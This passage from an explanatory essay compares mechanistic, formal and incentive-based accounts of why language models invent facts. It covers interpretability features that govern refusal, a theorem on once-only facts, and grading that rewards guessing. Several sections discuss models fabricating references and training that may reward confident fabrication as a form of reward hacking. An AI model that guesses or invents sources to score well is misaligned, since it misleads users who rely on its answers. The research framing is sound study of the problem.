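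Model families are often the least informative kinds to cite. Lu and colleagues found that the usual character seemed calm and methodical in Gemma, more like a teacher in Qwen, and warmer in Llama. "Because it is Gemma" might help someone predict how another version of Gemma would behave. But a family is mostly a group of models that one company trained in similar ways, so citing it only attributes the behavior to some unspecified part of that training. This is like explaining a trait with "because it is a dog" when only the ancestry that dogs share explains the trait.

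The right kind of network also depends on the question. Architecture and the number of steps matter for the cups, the training task matters for the poem that turned into code, and the character probably matters for the hostility that followed insecure code. In each case, a broader kind would include models without the property, and a narrower one would leave out models that have it for the same reason.

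A theorem about a class of networks covers every member, so researchers don't need to compare examples, though they still have to check that a real system belongs to the class. Without a theorem, they need comparisons, and the available models may not vary enough to show which kind of network a property depends on. If every popular chatbot had learned from the same web pages, for example, an effect of those pages could look like a property of language models in general. Researchers would have to train a model on different text to find out.

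## Why language models invent facts: the three kinds compared

The student's invented reference is an example of hallucination, in which a language model produces a plausible but false statement. Researchers have proposed mechanistic, formal and teleological explanations for it, each with its own evidence and remedy.

### A default refusal

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting of a conversation, and it continued with "Pickleball". Sentences that begin this way usually name a sport, so the model named one, although it had no information about anyone of that name. When they asked about his sport in a conversation, the model replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. Developers train models to decline such questions, and the researchers looked for the circuit that makes the model decline.

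They made an attribution graph for the first word of the apology. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features pushed more strongly towards apologising. Features that are active in almost any conversation switch on the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones, and the model replies "Basketball".

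The researchers then changed these features in the original model:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
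| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer instead of declining |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" features | Declines instead of giving a wrong answer |

The last two questions are close to the student's. Without any intervention, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Batson, one of the researchers. For Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active in this case. It seems that the model recognised Karpathy's name and that this was enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers.

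This explains why the model answered about Karpathy instead of declining, as it did about Batson, but not why it gave that title rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features should have produced a refusal about Jordan but didn't, and the other interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity.

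### Known and unknown names in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active for one group but not the other. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active for the film "12 Angry Men" and another for the made-up "20 Angry Men". The same two features distinguished real players, cities and songs from unfamiliar ones.

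To test what the features do, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. It normally declined to answer some of them. With the "unknown" feature strengthened, it declined almost all of them, and with the "known" feature strengthened, it declined slightly fewer than usual. Changing the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" feature greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

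The features also affected how the model recalls facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, and attend more to known names than unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. The feature can therefore interfere with recall as well as promote refusal.

Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base models, yet the features affected refusals in the chat versions. This suggests that the models learned to tell known names from unknown ones during pretraining, and that later training connected this ability to declining to answer. Two groups found much the same mechanism using different models and methods, which makes it more credible. But both mostly studied short questions about named entities, and whether a model recognizes a name is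 only a rough guide to whether it can answer a particular question about that entity.

### Facts that occur only once

A model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to decline in this way. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often such a model will state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The explanation is formal because it uses a theorem to derive the error rate from the kind of model and the kind of fact.

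The theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose a training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. To estimate how often a further statement from the same source would be about someone new, one can remove a statement at random and treat it as the next one. It is about someone new exactly when the text gave that person's birthday only once, so the estimate is 20%. This method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

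So about a fifth of the questions about birthdays will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If it answers the way its training text does, it will give dates for these people too. Each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the model will be wrong about 20% of the time overall. More exactly, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

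Here s is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, w is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For s = 0.2 and 100 million examples, this gives

0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ.

With only 10,000 examples the third term is about 0.9, so the theorem tells us nothing.

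To find δ, one takes all the answers the model gives more than a certain probability and compares how often they occur in its output and in real text. A calibrated model has a δ near zero. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" about every person it hasn't seen. It makes no mistakes, but that answer occurs far more often in its output than in the training text. Its δ is about 0.2, and the lower limit falls to roughly zero.

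Training tends to make base models calibrated. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the loss changes as one scales those probabilities up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and gradient descent will tend to find it.

The proof also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that the questions come from the same source as the training examples. Real text and real users don't fit these assumptions as neatly, which would probably produce more errors. The assumption that no pattern links the facts matters more, because a model could use such a pattern to guess better than chance. The earlier version of the theorem also needs assumptions about the unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of these assumptions, the theorem's limit no longer rules anything out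 once the training text is large enough.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in training. They then made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The second result is more convincing, because few other explanations would predict that making a model's probabilities less accurate reduces hallucination.

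### Models and facts outside the theorem

The theorem applies only to calibrated language models, so it doesn't imply that all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple, uncalibrated system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also doesn't cover most chatbots, because later training makes them less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

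The limit also doesn't depend on the transformer or on predicting one word at a time. It would apply to any calibrated model of text that contains arbitrary facts. So the kind named in "because it is a language model" is too broad in one way and too narrow in another. Marcus's *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* gives an explanation of the broader sort, that language models mimic what people say and never check facts. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Claude answered about Karpathy and declined about Batson.

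Another theorem covers a much larger class of models. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can give the true answer for every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, presumably including abstentions, so the two claims need not conflict. The theorem also gives no error rate, so it would hold even for a model that made one mistake in a billion answers.

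The theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data may not cover the student's reference. Kalai and Vempala argue that a published paper usually appears many times online, in other papers, indexes and its authors' CVs. They conclude that pretraining does not make invented references statistically necessary, and suggest that models may invent them for other reasons, such as having too little capacity to store every title.

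### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

The teleological explanation in Kalai and colleagues starts with an analogy to exams. A student who leaves a question blank gets no marks, so it is better to guess. Most tests of language models work the same way, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns nothing. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

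They propose penalising mistakes and stating the penalty in the question. For a chosen threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still scores 0. A model with confidence c in its answer can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when c is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80% confident gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 10% it loses 2.6, so it should decline.

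This shows that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading. It explains why models guess only if the grading also helped to make them guess. That could happen through companies' choice of models, since a company that tries several training methods and keeps the one that scores best will tend to keep models that guess. This process resembles natural selection more closely than gradient descent does, because the company compares several versions and discards some. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers nearly everything and gets over three-quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini declines more often and makes far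 fewer errors.

Grading could also affect the weights directly during reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward model scores long, confident answers higher than accurate ones, training will push the language model towards detailed fabrications.

Companies don't have to train models the way public tests score them, though. The developers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 trained them to decline some questions. Kalai and colleagues reply that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy, which discourages companies from doing it. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies make decisions, which the mathematics of guessing can't support.

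### Testing whether rewards cause invented references

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate a lack of knowledge from an incentive to invent. Naboulsi used 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. A third had well-known references, a third had obscure ones, and a third had none. Naboulsi registered the predictions in advance and compared base models with later versions of the same models, twelve versions in all.

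Later training raised the rate of fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with later training, but not in the three original base models. This effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the models with later training than in the base models. The difference was 41.5 points with three more versions included, one of them a base model that did fabricate more when asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer had less effect than asking for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

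To see what a careless judge might reward, Naboulsi trained a small preference model only on superficial features of the citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It ranked the output of models that had undergone later training higher 86% of the time, mostly because that output contained more citations.

All this suggests that training has rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that later training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and this did not happen. A model that has simply learned to follow instructions might also produce references whenever asked. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", and says a proof would require changing the reward during training.

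### Three predictions and three remedies

The three explanations lead to different predictions and suggest different ways to reduce hallucination:

| | Mechanistic | Formal | Teleological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Why a model answers one question instead of declining | Why base models get a certain share of arbitrary facts wrong | Why models still guess after later training |
| Prediction | Suppressing "known answer" features leads to refusals | Errors rise with the share of once-only facts and fall as calibration gets worse | Models guess less if their training penalises mistakes |
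| Remedy | Change features or the weights behind them | Let the model decline or look facts up | Change the grading |

Changing features has worked fairly well in experiments. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) trains the effect of such changes into the weights, so nobody has to intervene each time the model runs. On one set of questions that differed from the training data, hallucinations fell from 50.7% to 11.7%, while accuracy on questions the model could answer stayed above 95%. On another set, hallucinations fell only to 32.4%, and accuracy on known questions was 92.0% instead of 95.8%.

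Interventions can also recover facts that a model has stored but fails to use. *MoRFI* (2026) studied models that had become worse at recalling facts after further training on facts that were new to them. Changing a single feature restored some of the lost answers. Most of these were answers that a version without the harmful training could also give. *HACK* (2025) found that steering reduced hallucinations only when the model had the relevant knowledge. An intervention can't supply a birthday that was never in the training text, but it could make the model decline to answer, which is why CASAL's method can help with unknown facts.

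Looking things up supplies missing facts, but it doesn't stop all invention. Naboulsi cites research that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal tools, which search a database of cases before answering. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search may find nothing useful, and right-or-wrong grading would then still reward guessing.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested new grading rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tried a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a company that cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated how the grading worked, the remedy improved the score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers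 instead of declining.)

The models declined more often when the penalty for a mistake was larger, but not often enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. Telling a model about the penalty therefore isn't enough to make it guess only when it should. The experiment did not train any model under the new rules, so it shows that the rules would favour a useful remedy, but not that they would produce models that hallucinate less.

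### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we specify what each explanation is meant to explain. The theorem about once-only facts explains an error rate in base models. It can't explain the answer about Karpathy, which came from a chatbot, and the "known answer" circuit can't explain why base models get 20% of birthdays wrong, but neither limit is an objection to the explanation.

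The explanations also support one another. The formal explanation depends on calibration, which the training objective helps to explain. The formal explanation also implies that a model must become less calibrated to avoid these errors. The "can't answer" features are one way this can happen, because they make refusals far more common in the model's output than in ordinary text.

The explanations do conflict over what happens inside a model when it hallucinates. In the Karpathy case, the features for a known answer were active when they should not have been. A student who bluffs in an exam, by contrast, knows they are unsure and answers anyway. Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence that models can be in the student's situation. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, one feature tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones, yet the model still answered. The feature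 is also active in texts about things that are undisclosed or under investigation. Given one right and one wrong answer, its activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time. A model in the first situation needs a better signal of what it can answer, while a model in the second needs to make more use of a signal it already has.

The teleological explanation is compatible with either. Grading that rewards guessing might produce models that ignore signs of uncertainty, or models whose "known answer" features activate too easily. In the second case, the grading would have its effect through the circuit, and the two explanations would no longer compete.

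The findings also conflict on what later training does. Lindsey and colleagues describe hallucination as natural for a base model and say later training reduces it, whereas Naboulsi found that later training greatly increased invented references. Both could be right about different models and facts, but they can't both describe what later training generally does. Claude's developers may have trained it more carefully to decline, and there may be little reason for base models to invent references, as Kalai and Vempala argued.

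One experiment could address both conflicts. Researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same questions, penalising wrong answers in only one of them. If the reward causes invented references, the copy without the penalty should produce more of them, even though both copies started with the same knowledge. They could then compare how strongly a familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features in each copy. A difference would suggest that the reward works through that circuit. If the circuits were alike but one copy still guessed more, the cause would have to lie elsewhere in the network.
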